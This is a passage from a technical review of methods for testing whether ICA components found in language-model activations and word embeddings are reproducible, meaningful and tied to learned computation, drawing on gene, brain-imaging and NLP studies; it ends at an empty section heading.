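If a layer also fails the softer rule, Liu and Han halve the number of components and start again, down to a minimum of 16. For GPT-2 Small, the number would go from 768 to 384, then 192, and so on until a fit passes. Many layers in the three models passed at full size, but others needed fewer components.

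Halving chooses the number of components based only on whether a single fit converges, while OptICA and the stability-profile method, both used on gene data, are based on how the components behave across many fits. Halving is also coarse, since a layer that would have converged with 700 components gets 384 at most.

Reducing the dimensions can discard rare features and leave components that are mixtures, so a smaller fit isn't simply a part of the larger one. Two neighbouring layers with different numbers of components could therefore look different for reasons unrelated to the model. Liu and Han treat the accepted number of components as a sign of how hard a layer was to fit, which seems reasonable.

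### The results on GPT-2 Small

To measure the effect of the first two changes, Liu and Han fitted all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small with different numbers of tokens. The table shows how many layers passed.

| Tokens | Raw, strict rule | Raw, with 95% rule | Normalised, strict rule | Normalised, with 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
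| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

With a million tokens, plain FastICA passed on 2 of the 12 layers, and the improved version passed on 10. Most of the gain came from row normalisation, which brought the count to 8 under the strict rule. Total rounds also fell by about a fifth, from 3,492 to 2,741.

The two extra layers qualify only because the rule is softer. Their fits did not improve, and each still has a few components that never settled.

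More data did not reliably help. On raw activations, the strict rule accepted two layers with 1,000 tokens, seven with 100,000, and two with a million. This weakens Li and colleagues' explanation for BERT. A larger set of translated talks might not have been enough, and dividing each vector by its length might have helped more. But BERT is a different model, and nobody seems to have tried this on their data.

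Each entry in the table is a single count, with no estimate of how much it would vary with another random seed. A layer close to the limit could pass with one seed and fail with another, so the difference between 7 and 8 layers may be due to chance. The rise from 2 to 10 is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Settling down is not the same as coming back

Liu and Han call the components that pass their threshold "stable", meaning stable from one round to the next within a run. This is convergence, where the directions have almost stopped moving. Reproducibility would require several runs with different seeds to end up with the same directions.

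If a layer holds several thousand features and ICA can return only 768 components, each run may return a different subset of the features. By contrast, in the earlier example with two Laplace sources, the starting point affects only which source a search finds first, because a complete fit returns both.

Convergence is weak evidence that a fit is reliable, as the row for 1,000 tokens shows. Nine of the 12 layers passed the strict rule there, one more than with a million tokens, but 1,000 observations are far too few for 768 dimensions. If the fits used all 768 dimensions, even Gaussian noise would contain directions that single out one token and have an excess kurtosis of about 590. That is nearly twice 298, the highest value among the 50 GPT-2 components that Liu and Han later examined. ICA could therefore converge quickly with almost every component singling out one token, and another 1,000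 tokens would then give completely different components. With a million tokens, the excess kurtosis for noise drops to about 0.6, which is one reason to trust the large fits more.

The threshold can also be misleading in the other direction, since some of the flagged components could be quite reproducible. Suppose a component keeps swinging between two positions 10 degrees apart. It misses the threshold by a factor of about 150. But if two runs stop at opposite ends of the swing, their components still correlate at 0.98 and would count as copies under the clustering rule from the gene studies.

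Conversely, a component that moves slowly can pass the test before it has settled. If it turns by just under 0.8 degrees per round, it passes, although it might have turned another 40 degrees if the run had continued for 50 more rounds. This can happen where the measure of non-Gaussianity is almost flat, which is also where the data provide the least evidence about the right direction. A tighter threshold would catch more of these cases. McConn and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0000001, or about 0.03 degrees, on gene data and still relied on clustering to find which components recurred. In the three bacteria listed earlier, between 13% and 60% of the requested components were not in the robust set.

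Liu and Han do not report fitting a layer from several random starts and comparing the results. They fixed the seed that chose the token positions, but this only lets others draw the same sample. Their components are much less Gaussian than random directions, annotators could label most of the sampled ones, and some lie close to features from sparse autoencoders. All of this could be true of one run's components even if another run returned a different, equally interpretable set.

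Some indirect evidence supports these components. Each layer had its own fit, so a pattern that appears in several layers was found by several separate fits. In GPT-2 Small, a component for financial language appears in layers 4, 6 and 8, and one for the letter Z in layers 3 and 10, so those components are unlikely to be accidents of a single start. This evidence is weaker than a comparison between seeds, because labels such as "financial" are broad enough to cover different directions. The layers also share information through the residual stream, so a quirk of the token sample could reappear across layers along with the real features.

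Computing requirements don't explain the missing test, at least for a small model. One round on a million tokens with 768 dimensions takes roughly 2.4 trillion arithmetic operations, mostly in two large matrix multiplications. Repeating all 2,741 rounds ten times would take about two hours on a graphics processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second, and a hundred times would take about 18 hours. Ten runs would give up to 7,680 components per layer, and a table of all their correlations fits easily in memory. Gemma 2 2B has three times as many dimensions, so each round takes about nine times as much computation, but most research groups could still manage a few repeats on one layer.

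### A missing combination

No published study seems to have applied restarts, clustering and a cutoff together to a network's internal activations. The table shows how much of this each of the three studies did.

| Study | Data | Runs compared | Clustering across runs | Short list of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | word embeddings | 10 | Icasso | three highest-scoring words |
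| Myntti and colleagues | text embeddings | 8 | no, they compared the peaks directly | ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring words for the peak |
| Liu and Han | activations | none reported | none reported | tokens that score more than half the maximum |

The last entry is the closest thing to a module in the work on activations. To measure how much preceding text a component needs before it responds, Liu and Han find its largest absolute score and collect every example with the same sign and more than half that magnitude, which usually leaves about 20 examples. A single extreme token can exclude every other example. If the highest score is 40, the cutoff is 20, but adding one token with a score of 90 would raise the cutoff to 45, above all the other scores. The K² procedure would remove that token first and continue with the rest. Liu and Han use the list only to choose examples, so this matters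 less than it would if they used it to decide membership.

A separate line of work uses methods from brain imaging to look for groups of neurons that are active together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the outputs of a model's neurons like the signals from a brain scan and uses ICA to divide them into "functional networks". Liu and colleagues used such networks to decide which neurons to keep when making a model smaller, and their cutoff on the neuron weights is similar to the third step of the gene procedure. They also define an observation the same way the gene studies do, so their method would be the natural one to extend with restarts and clustering.

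*FNF* (2026) most directly needs a test between seeds. It uses the same variant of ICA, CanICA, to judge whether two language models belong to the same family, for example because one was built from the other, on the idea that related models have similar functional networks and unrelated ones do not. But two fits of the same model with different seeds will also differ somewhat. If they differ as much as fits of two unrelated models, the comparison can't identify a family, so any similarity between models has to be judged against the disagreement between seeds.

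## Which tests separate a real component from a repeatable artefact?

Refitting ICA with a new seed changes only the starting point of the search. A component that reappears is unlikely to be due to luck in the search, but it could still be due to one odd document, the choice of text or the network's architecture. To rule these out, researchers have to change the sample, the dataset or the network.

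| What changes | What this can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | a lucky start | a pattern caused by one corrupted token |
| The sample of documents | a pattern that depends on a few documents | a quirk of the whole collection, such as its formatting |
| The dataset | a pattern specific to one collection | a pattern found in all text, such as word frequency |
| The network's weights | a pattern that arises without training | a learned pattern that the network doesn't use |

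A real component should usually reappear with a new seed, sample or dataset. If it depends on training, it should disappear when random weights replace the trained ones.

Rerunning ICA with a new random seed is the easiest test for a component to pass. Pendse and colleagues found that components from repeated runs on one person's brain scan matched far better than components from different people's scans. A similarity score that would be good for components from different people may therefore be poor for components from different seeds, so the two comparisons need different cutoffs.

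### Bootstraps and split halves

*RELICA* (Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues, 2014) applied the bootstrap to scalp EEG recordings from 14 people doing a memory task. The method draws either whole trials or single time points at random, with repeats, and fits ICA to each new sample. It then clusters the resulting components with Icasso to identify those that recur.

RELICA combines this stability with dipolarity, a measure of how closely a component matches the pattern of voltages that a small patch of active brain tissue produces across the scalp. Many components from the brain and eyes were stable, but so was line noise, the interference from mains electricity. Artoni and colleagues note that a stable component with low dipolarity may also be a mixture that ICA failed to separate, or one of several components that depend on each other.

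Dipolarity is useful because it is based on physics rather than on the repeated fits. We have no comparable theory of what a real component in a language model should look like, so the second measure has to come from tests of what a component means and does.

Bootstrapping can require hundreds of fits. Groppe, Makeig and Kutas (2008), in *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons*, proposed a test that needs only three:

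1. Fit ICA to the full dataset.
2. Split the data into two comparable halves.
3. Fit ICA to each half.
4. Match each component from the full dataset with one from each half.
5. Accept the component if all three are significantly similar.

One split-half test put odd-numbered trials in one half and even-numbered trials in the other, because splitting the recording in the middle would have compared alert people with tired ones. It then matched components across the halves by pairing the two most similar, removing them and repeating. The usual alternative minimises the total distance over all pairs, but this can break up a good match to avoid a very poor one elsewhere, even though some components have no true counterpart.

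The test compares both a component's activity over time and its pattern across the scalp, because one can be reliable without the other. Groppe and colleagues showed this with 100 bootstrap samples of one recording. One cluster of components, for blinks and eye muscles, had a consistent scalp pattern but inconsistent activity. Another, mostly noise from a single electrode, had fairly consistent activity but an inconsistent scalp pattern.

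In a language model, a component's scores correspond to the activity, and its writing direction, the direction used to add it to the model's activations, corresponds to the scalp pattern. A component could therefore respond to the same tokens in every fit while its writing direction varied, and comparing only the scores would not reveal that variation.

Groppe and colleagues report that their test performed about as well as the bootstrap. Using the test, they also found that subtracting the mean of each whole segment made the components much more reliable than subtracting the mean of a short period before the stimulus. The same test could show whether dividing activations by their length makes components more reproducible, since Liu and Han's counts of converged layers don't measure reproducibility.

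The main drawback of a split-half test is that each analysis uses only half the data, so a weak but real component may fail. The result also depends on how the researcher splits the data.

### Resample documents, not tokens

Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and often a sentence, so their activations are similar. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a token's activation lies in the space spanned by the activations just before it. In two language models, this share reached about 80% of the variance when they used up to 100 preceding tokens. Some of this overlap is probably common to all text, but tokens from the same document are clearly not independent observations.

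Resampling tokens one at a time ignores the dependence between tokens from the same document. Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and one document is a long list of chess moves. ICA returns a component that is active only on that document. A bootstrap sample of tokens will include about 632 of the document's 1,000 tokens, some of them more than once, so the component will recur in every run. Splitting the data into odd-numbered and even-numbered tokens has the same problem, since each half gets 500 chess tokens.

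Drawing whole documents is a much better test, because about 37% of the bootstrap samples will then contain no chess. But the component can still appear in the other 63%, which is enough to pass the gene studies' rule that a component must occur in half of the runs. If it depended on three documents, it could appear in about 95% of the samples.

Splitting the documents into halves is a stricter test than bootstrapping for components that depend on only a few documents. A component that depends on one document always fails, because only one half contains it. A component that depends on two fails when both fall in the same half, which happens about 50% of the time. With three, all fall in the same half about 25% of the time. Several random splits would catch most of these cases and take far less compute than a hundred bootstrap fits.

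Dependence between tokens also reduces the information in a dataset. For an average over documents of *m* tokens, sampling variance rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between values from the same document. If *m* is 1,000 and *ρ* is only 0.05, the factor is about 51, so an average over a million tokens is about as precise as one over 20,000 independent tokens. The standard error of kurtosis for nearly Gaussian scores would then be about 0.035 instead of 0.005.

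### Do components recur in other datasets?

A component can recur in every half of a collection because of a quirk that runs through the whole collection. For example, web pages from one source might all contain the same menu. Fitting ICA to a separate collection tests whether the component depends on such a quirk.

Sastry and colleagues compared components across their five *E. coli* datasets, which came from different laboratories and technologies. They matched two components if each was the other's closest counterpart and their gene weights correlated at 0.3 or more. Of the 336 modules, 151 (45%) had a match in at least one other dataset. Five groups of matching modules spanned all five datasets, and nine more spanned three or four.

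Most of the 151 matching modules had a biological explanation, with 110 corresponding to known regulators. In the three older datasets, 30% to 50% of modules had no such explanation. Unexplained modules also varied more between repeated measurements of the same condition, which suggests that many were noise.

However, failing to recur doesn't prove that a component is an artefact. Some modules reflected genes that researchers had deleted or added in particular strains. Only one of these modules had a match in the other datasets, which didn't contain those changes. Likewise, a real component for legal language could be missing from a collection of poems.

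One-to-one matching also misses components that have merged, such as the CysB module from the smallest dataset (56 samples). A combination of ten modules from the largest dataset explained 47% of the variance in that module's weights. Looking for such combinations wouldn't work as a test for a full-size ICA fit with tokens as observations, because the fit has as many components as dimensions and some combination of them can reproduce any direction exactly.

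To compare fits from two collections of text, researchers need scores on the same tokens. They could apply both unmixing matrices to a third set of documents and correlate the resulting scores.

### A significance test for matching components

*Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) introduces a test that shows how often unrelated components would match by chance, which a cutoff such as 0.3 doesn't show. The test fits ICA to each person's brain scan separately and measures the correlation γ between the scores of components from different people.

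The null hypothesis is that the ICA search returned a random rotation of each person's whitened data, and that different people's underlying components have nothing in common except general properties such as smoothness. Under this hypothesis, γ² approximately follows a beta distribution:

γ² ~ Beta(1/2, (*ñ* − 1)/2), where *ñ* = 1/(mean of γ²)

The mean of γ² covers all pairs of components from different people. No simulation is needed, because rotating the components doesn't change the sum of their squared similarities. The number *ñ* works like a count of independent observations, and it is much smaller than the number of points in a scan because neighbouring points have similar values. Genuine matches raise the mean of γ² and lower *ñ*, making the test more conservative.

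The test also has to correct for the number of comparisons. Li and colleagues used the test to match ICA components of word embeddings in English, Japanese and Chinese. With 118 components per language, there are 41,772 cross-language pairs, and about 418 would pass an uncorrected 1% test by chance.

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar correct for multiple comparisons in three ways. They consider only each component's best match in another dataset, and adjust its p-value for having picked the best of *n* candidates. To start a cluster, they divide the permitted error rate by *nr*(*r* − 1)/2, where *r* is the number of datasets, so that even one false cluster is unlikely. To add a component to an existing cluster, they divide the rate by only *r* − 2, which limits the false discovery rate, here the share of clustered components that don't belong. The rule for starting a cluster is stricter because a false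 cluster is a worse mistake than one wrong member.

In simulated scans from 12 people, with a target of 10% for the error rates, the rate of false clusters was at or below about 10% in most conditions, but rose to 15% when the noise had heavy tails. The share of wrongly added components stayed well below 10%. ICA components of language data have heavy tails too, so their p-values may be slightly too small.

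### What the three languages had in common

Li and colleagues found 47 clusters, of which 26 included all three languages. Another seven matched English with Japanese, ten matched Japanese with Chinese, and four matched Chinese with English. The clusters contained 120 of the 354 components (34%). In one cluster, the English component for boats matched Japanese and Chinese components for fishermen and whaling.

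This is good evidence that some components don't depend on a single language, but a statistically significant match can be weak. A correlation of 0.147 was enough to start a cluster, and 0.111 was enough to join one. Two components that correlate at 0.147 share only about 2% of their variance. The gene studies required 0.9 before treating components from two runs as neighbours. A match in this test therefore shows that two components are more similar than chance would explain, which isn't enough to conclude that they represent the same concept.

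Japanese had the fewest clusters above the Icasso cutoff but the most matches with other languages. Japanese components appear in 43 of the 47 cross-language clusters, Chinese in 40 and English in 37. Differences this small could be chance, but they don't suggest that a language with more stable components shares more components with the others.

The test needs corresponding observations, which here means words with the same meaning. Li and colleagues describe the matrices they compared as covering all 50,000 words per language, but most of those words didn't come from the shared dictionary. If they correlated every position, most of the pairs were unrelated words, which would dilute genuine matches. This could also favour components that track word frequency, because they chose the non-dictionary words in order of frequency.

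The other problem is that they tested the centres of Icasso clusters. On *ISCTEST*, the page that distributes the test's code, Hyvärinen warns users not to combine the test with Icasso. The page doesn't explain why, but the test assumes that each dataset's components are perpendicular in whitened data, and cluster centres from different runs usually aren't.

Li and colleagues also asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched word lists had similar meanings. The raters agreed with each other 70% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.36). Kappa measures agreement between raters, not how often they accepted a match. The chance figure implies that they gave one of the two answers about 62% of the time, but Li and colleagues don't state which one. If all the lists came from matched components, the raters accepted at most about 62% of them.

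Hyvärinen notes that the test also works on a single dataset split in two. A researcher could split a collection of documents, fit ICA to each half, and compare the components' scores on a common set of tokens. This would avoid both problems and give the split-half test a p-value.

Even a perfect match across languages wouldn't rule out every artefact, because the same program produced all three sets of embeddings and could have introduced the same artefacts into each. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar acknowledge that their test doesn't distinguish brain activity from artefacts that occur in many people.

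### Shuffling components between runs

Pendse and colleagues' RAICAR-N method calculates a chance level for reproducibility differently. It starts with the two most similar components from different runs, adds the best match from every other run, and sets that group aside. It repeats this until it has used all the components. A group's reproducibility is the average absolute correlation between its members.

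For the null control, RAICAR-N pools the components from all runs, randomly reassigns them to runs, and repeats the matching. With 40 components per run and 100 shuffles, this gives 4,000 chance reproducibility values. A real group's p-value is one plus the number of chance values at least as high as its own, all divided by 4,001.

This control still contains real structure. Suppose 50 runs return the same 40 components. After shuffling, a run will lack any given component about 36% of the time. A group built around that component would contain true copies from about 64% of the runs, so its reproducibility would be about 0.64², or 0.4. The chance level therefore rises when the components are reproducible, which makes the test conservative.

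Pendse and colleagues applied this test to brain scans of 23 people. With one fit per person, four of eight well-known brain networks had p-values below 0.05, and two more were between 0.05 and 0.06. They then ran 50 fits, each on the combined scans of five randomly chosen people. All eight networks passed, as did six less familiar ones.

Some of this improvement probably comes from having more data in each fit. But two random groups of five from 23 people share about one person on average, so the 50 fits aren't independent, and shuffling the components doesn't correct for this. Language researchers would face the same problem if their samples shared documents.

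### Surrogate data

Another option is to refit everything on a Gaussian surrogate, a set of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The surrogate has no structure beyond the covariance, so any kurtosis or stability in the results comes from noise or from the method. No published study seems to have used this control for ICA on a network's activations.

For ordinary ICA, a surrogate needs the same number of rows and dimensions as the activations, but it doesn't need to match their covariance, because whitening removes it. Covariance does matter in Liu and Han's workflow, which divides each activation by its length before whitening, so a surrogate for that workflow has to go through the same step.

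Beating a Gaussian surrogate shows only that the data aren't Gaussian. Suppose whitened activations point in random directions, but 1% of them are ten times as long as the rest. Every direction then has an excess kurtosis of more than 70, although the activations favour no direction. A better surrogate would keep each activation's length and randomise its direction. ICA would find equally heavy tails in this surrogate, showing that the kurtosis came from the lengths.

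Surrogates with independent rows make the test too weak, because neighbouring tokens in real text have similar activations. Lubana and colleagues compared activations with a surrogate whose correlations across tokens don't depend on position in the text. They used it to study how activations change over a document, but refitting ICA to similar surrogates would show how much of the components' apparent stability comes from runs of similar tokens.

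Shuffling real data is simpler, but easy to get wrong. Reordering the rows has no effect, because ICA ignores row order. Shuffling each column separately removes the dependence between columns but preserves each column's distribution. If the columns have heavy tails, they then act as independent sources that ICA would find in almost every run. Stable components in this control are therefore not evidence that the real components are artefacts, unless those are also just single columns.

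For a comparison between languages, it is best to shuffle the translations. Pairing each English word with a random Japanese word leaves both sets of components unchanged and destroys only the correspondence between them. The similarity measured after shuffling gives a chance level for cross-language similarity, without refitting ICA or assuming a particular distribution.

### Are the components less Gaussian than random directions?

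Liu and Han compared kurtosis and found that their components were much less Gaussian than random directions in the same activations. The comparison rules out the possibility that unusually long activations give every direction heavy tails, and it shows that the search worked.

But ICA searches for the least Gaussian directions, so it would score better in this comparison even on pure noise, especially with as few as 1,000 tokens.

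Measuring kurtosis on documents left out of the fit is a stricter test. The excess kurtosis of a direction that ICA found in noise would drop to about zero. The chess component, which has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000 on the original text, would also fail because the new documents contain no chess. A component for a feature that occurs throughout the text would keep most of its kurtosis.

Refitting ICA to surrogate data lets it overfit noise as much as it could on the real data. The most extreme components from Liu and Han's fits to a million tokens should pass this test easily, because noise produces so little kurtosis in a sample that large. A single unusual document could still produce an extreme component, so even large fits are worth testing on new documents.

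### Untrained networks

A component can pass all these tests and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. If a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, its activations may stand out even when the weights are random. The component would then recur across seeds, samples and collections because the word recurs in the data.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on activations from Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several alternatives:

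- Models with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One version kept the trained word embeddings, and another randomised those too.
- Models at the very start of training.
- Trained models that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation.

They then had a language model write an explanation of each feature, based on the text that activated it most strongly. In the main test, the language model received text with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were correct. The score is the probability that it ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. They tested 100 features from each SAE.

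On the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the scores for the noise control were close to chance. Other common measures, such as how well the SAE rebuilt the activations, were also often similar for trained and randomised networks. The gap was larger for small models, where randomised networks scored lower. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

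Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in randomised networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests they were more abstract. An average interpretability score doesn't capture this difference, because an explanation such as "responds to the word *the*" is easy to check.

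Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks produce interpretable features. Language may already consist of many rare features in superposition, which random weights largely preserve. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. The researchers found some support for both explanations in small experiments, but didn't establish which matters more in full-size models.

These results are about SAEs, but ICA is likely to have the same problem, since rare and consistent tokens produce high kurtosis. An easy control would be to fit ICA to a trained network and a randomised copy, using the same text, and correlate the component scores. A component with a close match in the randomised network doesn't require training to appear.

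Such a component may still be important, because a trained network may rely heavily on knowing which word it has just read. But its stability and clear label are not enough to show that it reflects learned computation.

### Dependence that ICA leaves behind

ICA assumes that its components are independent, which researchers can check after fitting. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) did this for 300-dimensional word embeddings in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*. For each pair of components, they calculated E(*S*ᵢ²*S*ⱼ²), the average product of the squared scores. Because each component has variance 1, this average equals 1 if the two are independent. It is higher if they tend to have large scores on the same words, and lower if they tend to have large scores on different words.

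Whitening doesn't remove this kind of dependence. Suppose two components each have a score of 10 on 1% of words and 0 on the rest. If they are independent, both are active on 0.01% of words, and the measure is 1. If they overlap twice as often, the measure is 2, but their ordinary correlation is only about 0.01. Whitening can remove that correlation with a tiny adjustment of the axes, which leaves nearly all the overlap.

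Some components of the word embeddings were clearly not independent. The pair for cooked dishes and beer had a value of 1.93, and the pair for DNA and acids had 2.32. Words that belong to both topics, such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose", contributed most to the value for DNA and acids. Unrelated pairs had values close to 1, such as 0.99 for cooked dishes and a component for statesmen and astronomers. This rules out a general cause such as variation in the length of the embeddings, which would have raised the values for all pairs.

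Oyama and colleagues also asked a language model which of two components was more closely related to a third. One was the component with the highest dependence on the third, and the other was picked at random from the 30% with the lowest dependence. The model chose the high-dependence component 69% of the time and the low-dependence one 27% of the time, and was undecided in the remaining cases. When the component with the fifth-highest dependence was used instead of the highest, the model chose it 56.5% of the time.

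So these embeddings violate the independence assumption, and Comon's theorem doesn't guarantee that ICA has recovered their true sources. The components may still be useful, since ICA can find rare features that overlap occasionally. But strong dependence between two components is a reason to check whether they rotate within their shared plane when the documents change. If the plane recurs and the two axes don't, the pair should count as one two-dimensional structure, which a test that matches single components would wrongly discard.

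## Which tests show that a component means something and matters to the network?

A component that recurs in every run may still have no clear meaning, so researchers check whether people can tell what its highest-scoring words or tokens have in common. Even a component with a clear meaning may play no part in what the network does. To test this, researchers remove a component, or a group of neurons, and measure what changes.

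### Finding the odd word out

If a component of word embeddings has a clear meaning, its highest-scoring words should belong together, and people should notice a word that doesn't fit. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, tested this on 512-dimensional embeddings trained mostly on news and parliamentary text. Each question in their word intruder test combined the four most extreme words at one end of a component with an intruder from the top 10% of words for another component. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

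The intruder test included one question for each end of all 512 ICA components, or 1,024 in total, and the original embedding dimensions were tested the same way. Three annotators found the intruder in an average of 42% of the ICA questions and 31% of the questions for the original dimensions. All three found it in 190 ICA questions, compared with 90 for the original dimensions and about 8 expected by chance.

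The 42% looks low partly because most components seem to have a meaning at only one end. Musil and Mareček looked at the words for which a given component had the largest score. In about 70% of components, these words were mostly at one end. If one end of every component were perfectly clear and the other were noise, annotators would find the intruder in 60% of the questions (all of those about clear ends and, by guessing, a fifth of the rest). Corrected for guessing, the annotators' score corresponds to about 276 clear ends, enough for 54% of the components to have one each.

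Musil and Mareček also gave the test to two language models. The table shows the number of intruders found out of 1,024.

| Judge | Original dimensions | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 317 | not tested | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | not tested | 524 |

ICA did best with every judge, and PCA did slightly worse than the original dimensions. The rows are harder to compare with each other because GPT-3.5 answered each question five times, with the words in different positions, and had to be right at least three times to pass. If it guessed independently each time, it would pass only about 6% of the questions, so 20% is not the right baseline for it.

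The test covers only the most extreme words, so a component could pass even if the words with moderately high scores were unrelated. Another check is to multiply each word's scores on two components. In embeddings trained on fiction, one component scored highest on words for sounds and another on words for animals. The words with the highest products included "growl", "barking" and "purr", as expected if both labels were right. But Musil and Mareček picked most of their published examples by hand, so it isn't clear how often this works.

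### Labelling 150 components in language models

In a language model, annotators have to recognise patterns in running text. Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each of their three models. For each component, an expert read the examples that activated it most strongly, proposed a label, and wrote some prompts that should activate the component and some that should not. The expert revised the label until it fitted the results and then rated it.

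Of the 150 components, 127 (85%) received a high-confidence label, 8 a medium one and 7 a low one. The other 8 had no clear pattern. Given the sample size, the true share of high-confidence labels could plausibly be between 78% and 90%. Annotators tied 54 components to particular words, 33 to short phrases and 20 to sentence-level patterns. They tied others to initial letters, broad topics and repetitions of earlier text.

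One component in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small got the label "Gaming language". The table shows excerpts from its test prompts, with the component's score and its rank among all components in the layer.

| Part of the prompt | Should it activate? | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up" | yes | 21.5 | 1 |
| "the healers get overwhelmed by the damage" | yes | 16.4 | 1 |
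| "Don't leave before dinner unless everyone has arrived" | no | 0.2 | 634 |
| "the team gets overwhelmed by the workload" | no | −0.3 | 471 |

The last two prompts keep the sentence structure of the first two but replace the gaming vocabulary, so sentence structure can't explain the high scores. Liu and Han measured the second prompt's score at the word "by", which has nothing to do with games, so the high score must come from the words before it.

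A second expert then wrote new prompts for all 127 high-confidence labels. This audit supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other 6. On a scale from 0 to 10, 112 labels scored at least 8.

A supported label could still be quite inaccurate. The first expert labelled a component in layer 7 "Scientific research, Citation". The second expert narrowed this to the full stop after the title in a reference, but still gave the original label 9 out of 10. A formatted reference to the paper *Attention Is All You Need* scored −16.0 on this component, while a sentence about the same paper scored 0.1. A reader of the first label would expect the component to respond to discussions of research, but it apparently doesn't.

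The audit is also limited because only a few experts did the labelling, and the second saw the first's labels. A stricter test would give people only the label and ask them to predict which unseen passages activate the component.

These four prompts also can't show whether the gaming component responds to topics that nobody thought to test, such as recipes. Annotators could check for this by sampling passages from the whole range of scores and counting how many fit the label.

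Leaving out components that hadn't converged probably made little difference. In a layer accepted under the 95% rule, they make up about 5% of components. Even if none of them had a clear meaning, the share with high-confidence labels would fall only from 85% to about 80%.

A bigger problem is that Liu and Han didn't run the same audit on neurons, random directions or components from an untrained network for comparison. Heap and colleagues' results with sparse autoencoders suggest that some components of an untrained network would also get clear labels.

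The published labels also suggest that nearly Gaussian components are less likely to have a clear meaning. Only one of the ten sampled components with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less got a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. The data also determine nearly Gaussian directions least well, so a kurtosis cutoff might remove many components that are both unstable and meaningless.

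### An earlier result that went against ICA

In 2023, researchers developing sparse autoencoders found that ICA directions were no more interpretable than single neurons. They fitted ICA to a layer of neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each direction from five passages where the direction was highly active. GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the direction's values in ten other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true values. Sparse autoencoder features scored higher than both neurons and ICA directions.

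Liu and Han object that ordinary FastICA often fails on activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* used FastICA from scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library, for its ICA baseline. It ran FastICA on about a million examples and trained the autoencoders on 10 to 50 times as many.

The difficulty more likely comes from the activations than from the program, since Musil and Mareček used the same program and got good results on word embeddings.

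The arbitrary sign of ICA components may also have hurt the 2023 scores. The researchers chose passages with the highest average values, not the largest absolute values. If only one end of a component is meaningful, they would have examined the wrong end about half the time, unless they aligned the signs first.

Liu and Han found that experts can label most of the components from their version of ICA, but their audit doesn't show that these components are easier to interpret than neurons. The audit used different models from the 2023 study, took activations from the residual stream instead of a layer of neurons, and relied on human experts instead of automated scoring. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to refit the original layer with Liu and Han's improved method and score both ends of every component using the 2023 procedure.

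### How much context does a component need?

Some components respond to a single word wherever it appears, while others depend on what came before. Liu and Han measure this with the effective receptive field (ERF), which they calculate as follows:

1. Collect the component's strongest examples, usually about 20.
2. For each example, run the model on the final token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11.
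3. Stop when the component is again among the 15 strongest at the final token, with its original sign. The number of tokens used is the ERF for that example. If 11 tokens aren't enough, record 11.
4. Average over the examples.

A GPT-2 component for the word "after" has an ERF of 1.0, so the word alone is enough to activate it. The gaming component has an ERF of 3.2, and a component for repeated section headers has an ERF of 7.7. Most components in early layers need little context. Later layers have more components that depend on context, but the components that need the most context are often in the middle layers.

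A component's ERF is an average over its examples, so it is 6 both when every example needs 6 tokens and when half need 1 and half need 11. The ERF also can't exceed 11, so it can't distinguish a component that needs one previous sentence from one that needs a whole page.

In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to have a lower ERF, with rank correlations from −0.41 to −0.50. One possible reason is that rarely active components have higher kurtosis. If a component is either on or off, and is on for a share *p* of tokens, its excess kurtosis is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 6. A component for a word that makes up 0.5% of the text has an excess kurtosis of about 195. A component for a topic that covers 10% of the text stays active for many tokens in a row, so its excess kurtosis is only about 5.

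Researchers who keep only the highest-kurtosis components will therefore tend to keep those that represent words and short phrases and lose those that represent broader patterns. ICA probably has a similar bias, since it selects non-Gaussian directions and can return only a limited number.

This bias may also have made the components easier to label, because readers can spot a repeated word much more easily than a pattern that depends on earlier paragraphs. Seven of the eight components that the experts couldn't interpret had an ERF above 4. Liu and Han suggest that this also explains why high-kurtosis features got better automated interpretability scores in earlier work, although their own evidence is only a correlation.

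Annotators also have to remember that the model's activations at a token don't reflect the words after it. Liu and Han used a paragraph that contains the word "bank" four times. One sentence contrasted a bank that has "counters, accounts, and vaults" with "a bank of earth holding the river in place". At the second "bank" in that sentence, several of the strongest GPT-2 components were financial. This isn't an error, because the model had already processed "accounts, and vaults" but not "of earth".

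### Can a few components predict a concept?

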